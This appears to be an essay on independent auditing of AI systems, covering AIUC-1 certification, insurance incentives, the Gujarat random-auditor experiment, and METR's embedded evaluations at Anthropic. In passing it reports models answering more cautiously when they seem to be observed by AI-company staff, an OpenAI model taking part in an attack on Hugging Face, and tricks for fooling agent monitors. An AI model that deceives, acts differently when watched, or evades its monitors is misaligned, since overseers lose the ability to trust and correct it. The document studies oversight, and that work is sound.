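AIUC maintains the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and arranges insurance, roles that other schemes usually separate. At least one company, ElevenLabs, both contributed to the standard and holds a certificate. This overlap may reflect how few people understand agent security. Still, AIUC needs to attract certificate holders to grow, and auditors who fail many applicants don't help it do that.

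### Adding an accountant's signature

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint offering that combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combined assurance for AI agents.

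SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other well because SOC 2 can cover the company's ordinary controls, such as who may change the agent's instructions, and AIUC-1 tests what the agent does when someone attacks it. In the SRLabs case, looking at the model alone would have missed the easiest way in, a debugging mode that exposed the AI assistant's credentials.

SOC 2 also brings licensed accountants, ethics rules and peer review. Those did not prevent the doubts about Delve's reports, and peer reviewers may be poorly equipped to judge whether 900 attacks on an agent were the right ones. The seller still chooses the auditor, and removing that conflict of interest would require changing who assigns and pays the auditor.

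### When an insurer would care

AIUC uses insurance to address the conflict of interest. An insurer that covers a bad agent may have to pay out, whereas an accountant who signs a bad report may face no consequences. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, which reported the company's latest funding round in September, sums up the idea as "The premium becomes the audit". As a partial precedent, insurers helped to fund Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, in the 1890s, when electrical wiring was new and causing fires.

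The experiments on credence services also give some reason for hope. In the 936-person laboratory market described earlier, buyers and sellers gained far more from trade when sellers were liable for solving the problem than when buyers could only verify which service they had received. A start-up may not have enough money to compensate buyers itself, so insurance can make its promise to do so more credible.

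How much an insurer cares depends on how much of the loss it would pay. Let *p*₀ be the yearly chance of a loss without careful testing and *p*₁ the chance with it. If the loss is *L*, the policy limit is *K* and the policy covers a share *a* of the causes, careful testing saves the insurer

$$(p_0 - p_1) \times a \times \min(L, K)$$

Suppose testing costs $100,000 and cuts the annual chance of a $10 million loss from 10% to 2%. An insurer that covers the whole loss saves $800,000 a year, so it should insist on the testing. If the policy's limit is $1 million, the insurer saves only $80,000, less than the testing costs. If the policy also excludes prompt injection, and half of all losses come from that, the saving falls to $40,000. Only the first insurer has a financial reason to require testing, even though the agent is equally dangerous in all three cases.

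Neely repeats the claim that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage. An insurer with a $1 million limit would pay 0.5% of that, leaving the rest to the agent's maker, its customers or the people it harmed. A liability policy normally pays only when the maker is legally responsible, so a customer whose contract waives most claims against the maker may get nothing.

An underwriting agency can design and sell policies for insurers, which pay most of the claims, while the agency earns a commission on every sale. If the agency also sells the certificate, it may profit from a lenient standard for several years before the claims arrive. A buyer should ask who pays the claims, up to what limit, and what the policy excludes.

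Insurers can also make money on bad agents if they charge every agent enough. They need to tell good agents from bad ones only if a competitor might attract the good ones with a lower premium, and telling them apart requires data on losses. Suppose 2% of certified agents and 4% of uncertified ones lead to a claim each year. An insurer would need to follow about 1,100 of each for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Until they have such data, insurers that give certified agents a discount are relying on their opinion of the certificate rather than evidence that it works.

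When agents share an underlying model, a single new jailbreak could affect hundreds of them in the same week, so a first year with few claims may be little help in predicting the second. The jailbreak could also produce more claims at once than the premiums can cover, which gives insurers a reason to keep coverage limits low.

Cyber insurance, which has existed much longer, is not a very encouraging example. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined the policies and pricing rules that insurers had filed with US regulators. They found that some insurers adjusted premiums for a company's security, while others charged a flat rate.

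Many insurers have not taken even that step for AI. Romanosky and Celine Robinson studied insurers' filings again for the research organisation RAND in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that some insurers explicitly exclude AI losses, but most of the market has not declared a position. An insurer that hasn't decided whether it covers a chatbot's mistakes is unlikely to reward a customer for testing the chatbot well.

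*Does AI need its own insurance market?* (Snape, 2026) reports that dedicated AI policies are gaining ground, but that much of the risk is still spread across policies for cyberattacks, professional errors, directors' liability and ordinary accidents. When four insurers might each pay part of a loss, none gets the full benefit of preventing it. Demand is also uncertain. *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026) reports that Neil Kessler, who runs the insurance broker CRC Specialty, expects harder conversations with clients about potential losses and insurance budgets.

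### Guarantees from the tester

AIUC-1 concerns the agent's maker, but a red teamer could also offer a guarantee to pay if someone later exploits a flaw that the test missed. WhiteHat Security, which scanned websites for vulnerabilities, offered some customers such a guarantee. It promised a refund and a contribution to their costs if an attacker got in through a flaw it should have found.

A guarantee has to be large to change a tester's behaviour, because so few missed flaws come to light. In the earlier example, the weak tester missed 36 more serious flaws per 100 jobs than the strong one, but clients discovered only 1.8 more breaches, so careless work would add only 1.8 payouts per 100 jobs. If a tester can save $20,000 per job by skimping, the guarantee has to pay about $1.1 million per breach to make skimping unprofitable. A guarantee that only refunded a $35,000 fee would cost the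 careless tester an average of $630 more per job than the careful one.

Few freelancers could pay $1.1 million, so an insurer would have to back the guarantee, and would have the same difficulty judging their work. A smaller guarantee could work if it covered flaws that a second tester found, because the client wouldn't have to wait for a breach. If the second tester finds 80% of what the first one missed, a penalty of about $70,000 per missed flaw would be enough. The 80% is optimistic, since flaws that one good tester misses are probably hard for the next one too. The client would also have to pay for the second test and agree with the first tester beforehand on what counts as a serious flaw.

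## Paying and assigning auditors differently: the Gujarat experiment

Under peer review, insurance and guarantees, the company being examined still chooses its examiner. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists tested what happens when it loses that choice. The auditors there measured factory pollution, so the researchers could repeat the measurements and check which auditors had reported truthfully.

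### How factories bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The scheme had formal safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit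 of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and inventing the results.

Reputation could still bring an auditor business in this market, but the most useful reputation was for leniency.

### Four changes at once

The study covered 473 factories in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 went on hiring auditors as before. The new system included back-checks, in which someone independent repeats part of an audit to see whether the auditor reported truthfully.

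| Change | What the researchers did | Effect on the auditor's incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Drew each factory's auditor at random | Leniency wins no future work, and the factory can't dismiss a strict auditor |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Paid 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the result | The fee covers the cost of measuring |
| Back-checks | Had engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings, unannounced, typically 10 days later | An invented reading may come to light |
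| Accuracy bonus (2010 only) | Paid 52,500 rupees to the most accurate half, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the last | Inaccuracy costs money |

An auditor gains from a false report if

$$b + s > q \times L$$

where *b* is what the factory will give for a clean report, in bribes or future work, *s* is the saving from skipped measurements, *q* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is the loss that follows. Under the old system *b* and *s* were large and *q* was close to zero. Random assignment leaves only the bribe in *b*. Back-checks raise *q*, and better pay raises *L*, because the auditor has more to lose.

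Duflo and colleagues argue that each change would be weak on its own. Without back-checks, auditors could collect a higher fee without measuring anything. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable despite the back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

### Readings just below the limit

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some of the factories that had hired their own auditors, without warning the auditors. The legal limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors placed 73% of these factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. Auditors reported 7% of the factories as over the limit, while 59% were over it in the back-checks.

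The next table covers all eight pollutants in the analysis, using the researchers' estimates.

| | Factory chose the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| False reports of compliance | 28.8% | 5.4% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. If auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal, those who worked for the factories passed 65% of violations, compared with 14% under the new system. The likelihood ratio of a passing result rose from about 1.5 to about 7, and the probability that a factory with a pass had met the limit rose from 66% to 92%.

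In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firms reported many more violations when the factory hadn't hired them, so better auditors don't explain the difference. A single rating for each firm would not have shown this, because a firm's honesty depended partly on who was paying.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the factories' emissions again. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%.

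Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, probably because the board saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

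The average reduction also depends on a few factories in the comparison group with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They believe the high readings were genuine, because those factories had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water.

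### Which change mattered most?

The experiment can't show what effect each part of the new system had, because every factory under it got the whole package. The sample of 473 factories was too small to test each part separately.

The bonus started a year later than the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. The pollution auditors reported had been falling gradually under the new system, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The timing wasn't randomised, though, so something else that changed that season could have caused the rise.

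The bonus probably didn't work alone. By the researchers' estimate, taking and analysing the samples cost an auditor 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, while the gap between the best and worst pay was only 17,500. An auditor who cared only about that year's fees would still have done better to invent the numbers. Many must have feared losing their certification or their place in the scheme. Once an auditor had taken the samples, however, reporting the results truthfully cost nothing extra and could earn the bonus.

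Back-checks may also have had a separate effect. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at one comparison factory reported more accurately on others in that group, apparently because they realised those reports might be checked too. A regulator who copied only the random assignment would have little reason to expect an 80% fall in false reports.

### The reform after 2015

According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the board's leadership agreed in 2012 to random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. The changes took effect in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence who audits whom. The factories pay a fixed charge.

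It is less clear how much rechecking is done. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* said that the new guidelines required it, but the list of adopted recommendations in 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* includes only the random assignment and the fee. J-PAL's later account gives no figures on audit accuracy since 2015. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effect might fade, for example if auditors began colluding with the people who checked them.

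India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. Under rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), auditors will be assigned to projects at random. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and another clause lets auditors take work assigned by a project's own developer. If such an audit can replace a randomly assigned one, the old conflict of interest will return. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* also criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and in the division of authority.

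The same research project tried sending government inspectors to factories more often. Its final report, reposted by Grantome, calls the resulting improvements costly, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many factories to get a few to clean up.

Writers on company accounts have proposed similar reforms. *The PCAOB as Third Party Payer* (2019) applies the Gujarat result to financial audits, proposing that the US audit regulator pay the auditors. POGO's *Accounting's Big Lie* considers having a regulator, stock exchange or insurer assign auditors, and suggests paying a "Red Team" a bounty for problems it finds in the books.

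### A clearinghouse for AI audits

The closest proposal for AI is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). This memo objects that claims about AI safety still rest on tests by developers or by vendors they select. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee private auditors, assign their work and fund them through industry fees. The memo recommends private auditors under government oversight partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

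| | Gujarat experiment | Proposed clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | The law required factories to submit audits | Companies opt in to the fee |
| Who may audit | Firms certified by the state board | Firms accredited against minimum standards |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a central pool | Funded by industry fees |
| Assignment | Random | By the clearinghouse, as a neutral intermediary |
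| Back-checks | 20% of readings | Not among the four recommendations |
| Pay for accuracy | In the second year | Not among the four recommendations |

The proposal would remove the developer's power to choose a lenient auditor. It would also weaken evaluators' incentive to soften their findings in the hope that the company will invite them back, which Bak-Coleman (2026) describes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. But the proposal's main recommendations omit the parts of the Gujarat package that gave auditors a reason to work carefully, so a clearinghouse could end favouritism and still pay for superficial audits. Since the clearinghouse would oversee the auditors anyway, it could add back-checks without changing the rest of the design.

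The opt-in fee is a bigger weakness. If developers can avoid an assigned auditor by not paying, the ones with the most to hide have the strongest reason to stay out. Customers, insurers or legislators would have to penalize developers for staying out.

Neutral assignment also doesn't have to be random. But if an official uses judgement to match auditors with developers, both can lobby that official. Gujarat's software prevents this.

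Pooled payment has other supporters. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund run by an independent non-profit. Assessors would need a track record in red teaming, which brings back the cold-start problem. When Anthropic agreed in September 2026 to pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, it said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

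### Can anyone back-check an AI evaluation?

A back-check in Gujarat compared the auditor's reading with one an engineering college took at the same chimney with the same equipment, and the law set a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. AI evaluators have no equivalent limit. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* reports that when the US government asked for comments on AI accountability, respondents disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before people had agreed on criteria for them.

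Chance also matters more in back-checks of AI audits. As with bug bounty reports, an attack that works only occasionally may succeed for the back-checker and not for the auditor, even if both worked equally hard. Chimney readings also vary from day to day, but in Gujarat the errors could average out over many readings. A team that audited 15 factories, measuring about seven pollutants on each of three visits, took roughly 315 readings a year, so the colleges would have repeated about 63 of them. At the same rate, an AI auditor who does ten jobs a year would face two back-checks.

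Repeating an investigation could be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, to investigate a hacking incident. OpenAI paid for the tokens. Repeating one in five such investigations in full would add an average of $80,000 to the cost of each, excluding salaries. The developer would also have to keep the tested version of the model available and give a second group access to confidential systems.

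Splitting the job in two would cost less. A back-checker could replay a random sample of the attacks in the auditor's log, which would take only a few hours and would expose invented results. Planted flaws would help catch an auditor whom replaying would miss, one who honestly logs 500 easy attacks but never looks at the refund tool.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version of the same idea, in which whoever commissions the audit secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. They considered back-checks a good substitute because pollution varies anyway. For AI, planting a change seems better than back-checking, because a developer can alter a copy of a chatbot more easily than a factory can alter its emissions.

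Auditors could then receive a bonus based on the share of planted flaws they find. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) rejects any reward that depends on an evaluator's findings, but this bonus should be compatible with that rule as long as it doesn't depend on what the auditor concludes about the real system.

### What random assignment costs

Random assignment can send the wrong specialist. Suppose AI auditors are split equally among three specialities, and each finds 80% of serious flaws in their own field and 50% in the others. An auditor drawn at random would find 60% on average. A specialist chosen by the developer would find 80%, but may leave some out of the report in the hope of repeat business. If the specialist reports less than three-quarters of what they find, readers would learn of more flaws from a randomly assigned auditor who reports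 everything. Auditors hired by Gujarat's factories reported only about 35% of violations, and at that rate the chosen specialist would disclose 28% of the flaws.

Drawing at random among specialists in the right field would avoid most of this loss, but only if the field has enough of them. With two qualified firms, the clearinghouse could hardly revoke one's accreditation, so the threat of doing so would have little effect.

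New auditors also need time to learn how a developer's systems work, and each change of auditor gives more people access to the developer's secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where learning about a client is expensive, as in financial auditing. However, longer assignments also give auditors and clients more time to become friendly.

The other drawback affects auditors with good reputations. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a companion study of the same market, measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that factories had chosen themselves. Most understated pollution, but a few showed no detectable bias. Moving from the less accurate quarter of firms to the more accurate quarter was associated with fees about 12% higher, and with 22% fewer costly penalties for the factories they audited. With so few firms, the difference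 in fees could easily be due to chance.

Duflo and colleagues suggest that cleaner factories paid more for accurate auditors to show the board that they had little to hide. The head of the board told the researchers that it knew the good auditors from the bad. So a reputation for accuracy had some value even here, because the board had the experience to recognise it and the power to impose penalties. Flat fees and random assignment remove that reward for accuracy.

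A clearinghouse could make auditors compete on reputation again by giving more work to those who do well on back-checks and planted flaws. Clients' satisfaction would not affect how much work they get. The Gujarat researchers allocated factories according to each audit firm's capacity, and a clearinghouse could multiply that capacity by an accuracy score. Newcomers could start with a few assigned audits instead of having to persuade a first client.

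A company that wants to find the flaws in its own chatbot gains little from these measures, because it doesn't want a lenient tester and a random draw would stop it from picking a suitable one. Assignment is more useful when the report is for someone else, such as a bank deciding whether to let a vendor's AI agent handle payments. Without waiting for a federal clearinghouse, the bank could agree on a fixed testing fee with the vendor, choose the tester itself, and have another tester replay part of the log.

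## Reputation without a platform: METR and other evaluators of frontier models

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, mostly choose evaluators from a few organisations they already know. These evaluators publish reports that anyone can criticise, so their reputations depend partly on readers who never hired them. METR, the best known, is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents.

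### Donations and a public record

METR is funded by donors including foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It takes no money from AI companies, though it uses the tokens and model access they provide for free. It now also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

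METR's *Updates* page reports that donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so METR can afford to turn down a company's money. Other well-known groups do accept company money. Epoch AI, a research group that built a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI, gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also some from large AI companies such as Google, according to its *Support us* page.

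METR's public record is much more detailed than a freelancer's profile. It includes tests of new models, reviews of companies' own risk reports, and two three-week exercises in which testers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. METR has also published reports of its own failures, including the theft of a key that gave attackers access to public models.

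### From informal pilots to a desk at Anthropic

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR's first work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be described as an audit. Confidentiality agreements covered everything, and METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed risks from AI agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that it had noted any redaction important to its conclusions. The terms of METR's work still differ between engagements. The table compares four later arrangements with Anthropic: a test of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, which METR (2026) summarised in September; Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*; METR's (2026) *Independent Assessment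 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*; and the team that METR has placed inside the company.

| Work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 test | The model for ten business days, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview | Review and edit it |
| October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact it |
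| Study of AI research speed | Extensive non-public data | Redact anything non-public |
| Embedded team | Nearly everything Anthropic's own risk team can see | Remove information in agreed categories |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the embedded team on October 15. 春夏冬 (2026) gives the details in a Japanese article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six METR employees get company computers, desks and access to internal tools. They can't see customers' data or legally privileged information, and they need special approval to see how the models are built. Anthropic can't block publication. It can remove passages that fall into certain categories and has the final say on which passages do, though METR may tell the public how much access it actually got.

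Working as insiders could also affect what evaluators observe. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at the non-profit Transluce found frontier models adapt to whoever they seem to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company.

### Reading the October review

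Anthropic concluded in its risk report that, as of July 15, 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). METR agreed in its review, but a buyer who treated that agreement like a five-star rating would miss most of what the review contains.

METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to do such harm, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. The conclusion may therefore stop being true as soon as Anthropic builds a more capable model, and METR's summary for Mythos 5.1 had come out seven weeks before the review did.

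The next table sets out three of METR's judgements, as 春夏冬 reports them, and how far an outsider can check each one.

| METR's judgement | Reason | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was low | The models' abilities were limited | Partly, by testing released models |
| Anthropic's benchmark is a poor guide to whether a model could evade its monitors | It omits tricks such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate | Mostly, from a description of the benchmark |
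| The monitoring was weaker than public information suggested | Examples in the private version of Anthropic's report | No, unless Anthropic publishes them |

METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld. It also pointed out that real incidents had since involved the kind of trick the benchmark omitted.

Jurkovic and colleagues say at the top that their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. They had no way to find an incident that Anthropic had left out of that report. They also disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but say that it redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions during its checks. Readers have to take their word for this, though three named people would be lying if it were false.

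METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk if there had been one. This limits how much anyone should learn from a verdict of "low", even if METR is honest. For example, if these methods led to that verdict for 95% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones, its likelihood ratio would be about 1.6, and a reader who was 90% confident that the models were safe should become about 93% confident.

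METR is equally candid in its other work. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and admitted they were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions.

### More access, less to show

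By November METR had seen far more of Anthropic's evidence but could publish less of it. In the study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see how much was withheld, though not what it showed. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert who saw it might well have disagreed with METR.

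In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, scientists can judge whether the conclusions follow. This makes it easier to recognise competent evaluators and harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

### Spouses, friends and free tokens

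On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier AI companies to embed evaluators such as METR, comparing these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

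Gyges also links METR's funding to investors in Anthropic. They provide most of the funds of Coefficient Giving, a major funder of non-profit work on AI. Coefficient Giving supported the organisation from which METR split off, and later financed a programme at the research organisation RAND that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but concedes there is no proof. Finally, unlike bank supervisors, METR has no legal powers, so Anthropic can end its access whenever it likes.

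Similar doubts arose about METR's investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model took part in the attack, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. This answers the concerns about money and timing well, but personal ties can make investigators lenient even when no money is involved.

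Critics also object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has long treated preventing AI catastrophe as a priority. Sharing the movement's beliefs might lead an evaluator to exaggerate danger, while having friends at an AI company might lead the same evaluator to play it down, and the two biases won't necessarily cancel out.

AI companies and safety officials reasonably respond that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating their models. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. A rule against any friendship with the people under review would leave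 very few qualified evaluators.

But a shortage of experts doesn't justify assigning those with the closest ties to the most sensitive cases. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be cheap and probably worth doing.

The embedded team could make the problem worse. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among employees was a recipe for "cultural capture". Chiodo said that auditors who join the Friday drinks befriend the staff and then find it hard to criticise the company. Yet he also thinks that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and embedding gives them that access.

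The complaint about free tokens may be the easiest to address. Stan reports that OpenAI supplied $400,000 worth for the Hugging Face investigation. That is roughly 0.6% of the $71 million METR had recently raised, so METR could presumably have paid for them itself. Gyges puts the value of METR's free tokens from all companies in the millions, which would be harder to replace. Even if METR paid full price, it would still depend on the companies for things they don't sell, such as unreleased models and incident records.

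METR also used those tokens to run a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. A related model might share whatever fault caused the incident, so a careful investigator would want to repeat the most important parts of the analysis with a different company's model.

### Minimum conditions and an undefined auditor

On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with five minimum conditions for embedding evaluators. More than 100 people have now signed it. The table compares the five conditions with Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

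| Forum's condition | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control and no other significant business with the company | No payment, but free tokens and personal ties |
| Several evaluators with different views and expertise | Only METR has the deepest access so far |
| Public methods and findings, with redactions only for specified reasons | Anthropic can't block publication but decides what falls into the removable categories |
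| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Donors pay METR, but Anthropic admits evaluators voluntarily |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team, usually without details of how models are built |

METR does well on payment and access, and less well on how much of the evidence outsiders can see. The conditions wouldn't necessarily solve that problem, because they allow companies to redact information to protect critical intellectual property. Anthropic could probably have defended its November redactions on those grounds.

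The first condition is harder to meet for Accenture, the consultancy that Anthropic pays directly for evaluation work. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but if it is planning a joint investment of that size, it surely has other significant business with Anthropic.

The signatories include a member of METR's policy staff and the heads of other evaluation groups, who would get more work and better terms if companies accepted the conditions.

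Eleven days later, the White House released its Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies that sign it, including Anthropic, pledge to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess them. Desai (2026), the head of Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord has a serious gap because it doesn't say who qualifies as an assessor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Schellman sells such services, as Desai discloses, and would benefit from rules requiring accredited assessors, but the gap is real. For now, each company can largely write its own definition, though California has begun to set rules by law.

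Desai adds that a firm deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews. This could apply to METR as well as consultancies, because METR prototyped the approach behind many AI companies' safety policies. An accounting firm would have no such history, but it might not notice that a benchmark omits the most dangerous way to fool a monitor.

### When a good name keeps an evaluator honest

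An evaluator who softens a report risks its reputation with outsiders, while one who is honest risks losing the client. Let *g* be what the evaluator gains immediately from a favourable report, *ℓ* the chance that honest criticism ends the relationship, and *V*_client the value of future work with that client. Let *d* be the chance that outsiders discover a softened report, and *V*_public the value of everything that depends on their trust, such as donations, other clients and influence. Honesty pays if

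$$d \times V_{\text{public}} \geq g + \ell \times V_{\text{client}}$$

Suppose an evaluator has no fee at stake and values future access to one company at $10 million and public trust (*V*_public) at $50 million. If criticism has a 30% chance of ending the access, honesty costs $3 million on average, so it pays as long as outsiders would discover a softened report at least 6% of the time. If only the client reads the report, *V*_public is zero and honesty never pays. A freelance red teamer is in this situation when the client wants good news and keeps the report confidential.

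Redactions reduce *d*, the chance of discovery. If they cut it from 10% to 4%, the expected loss from softening the report falls from $5 million to $2 million, and the evaluator would do better to soften it. So even a redaction that protects a genuine trade secret weakens the evaluator's incentive to be honest.

METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that *ℓ* may be fairly low. In March, METR reported several new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Less than seven months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than it gave any other evaluator. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Perhaps Anthropic keeps inviting METR because praise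 from a known critic is more persuasive. But METR agreed with Anthropic in both October and November that the risk was low, and a report that could stop a profitable launch would test the relationship much more.

Arthur Andersen, formerly one of the world's five largest accounting firms, shows that a valuable name and a wide audience aren't always enough to ensure sound audits. Investors around the world relied on its work. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid it about $52 million, while Andersen's worldwide revenue was around $9 billion. The firm had far more to lose than Enron could pay, yet it approved accounts that hid huge debts. After Enron collapsed in 2001, clients left Andersen. A court convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

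The usual explanation is that the partners who handled Enron had different interests from the firm. Losing the client would have hurt those partners badly, while the damage to Andersen's name fell on tens of thousands of colleagues. *V*_public in the inequality should therefore count only what the people who write the report would personally lose.

METR has an advantage because it is small and often puts its authors' names on its reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes would each suffer damage to their reputation if their review turned out to be dishonest. But an evaluator who hopes to work for Anthropic has a private reason to stay on good terms with it, much as Andersen's partners did with Enron.

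A discredited AI evaluator would also be harder to replace than a discredited auditor. Andersen's clients could move to four similar firms, but a developer that stopped using METR would have trouble finding another team with the same experience. Outsiders might forgive a bad report because they had nobody else to trust. More evaluators would make the threat of losing a good name more credible.

### How could a newcomer join?

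Anthropic has set out three levels of access, which evaluators could move up through. At the first level, an evaluator gets only what Anthropic considers necessary for a narrow study and needs its approval to publish. At the second, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic may still remove certain kinds of information, but the evaluator can say whether the removals were justified. METR is the only evaluator at the third level.

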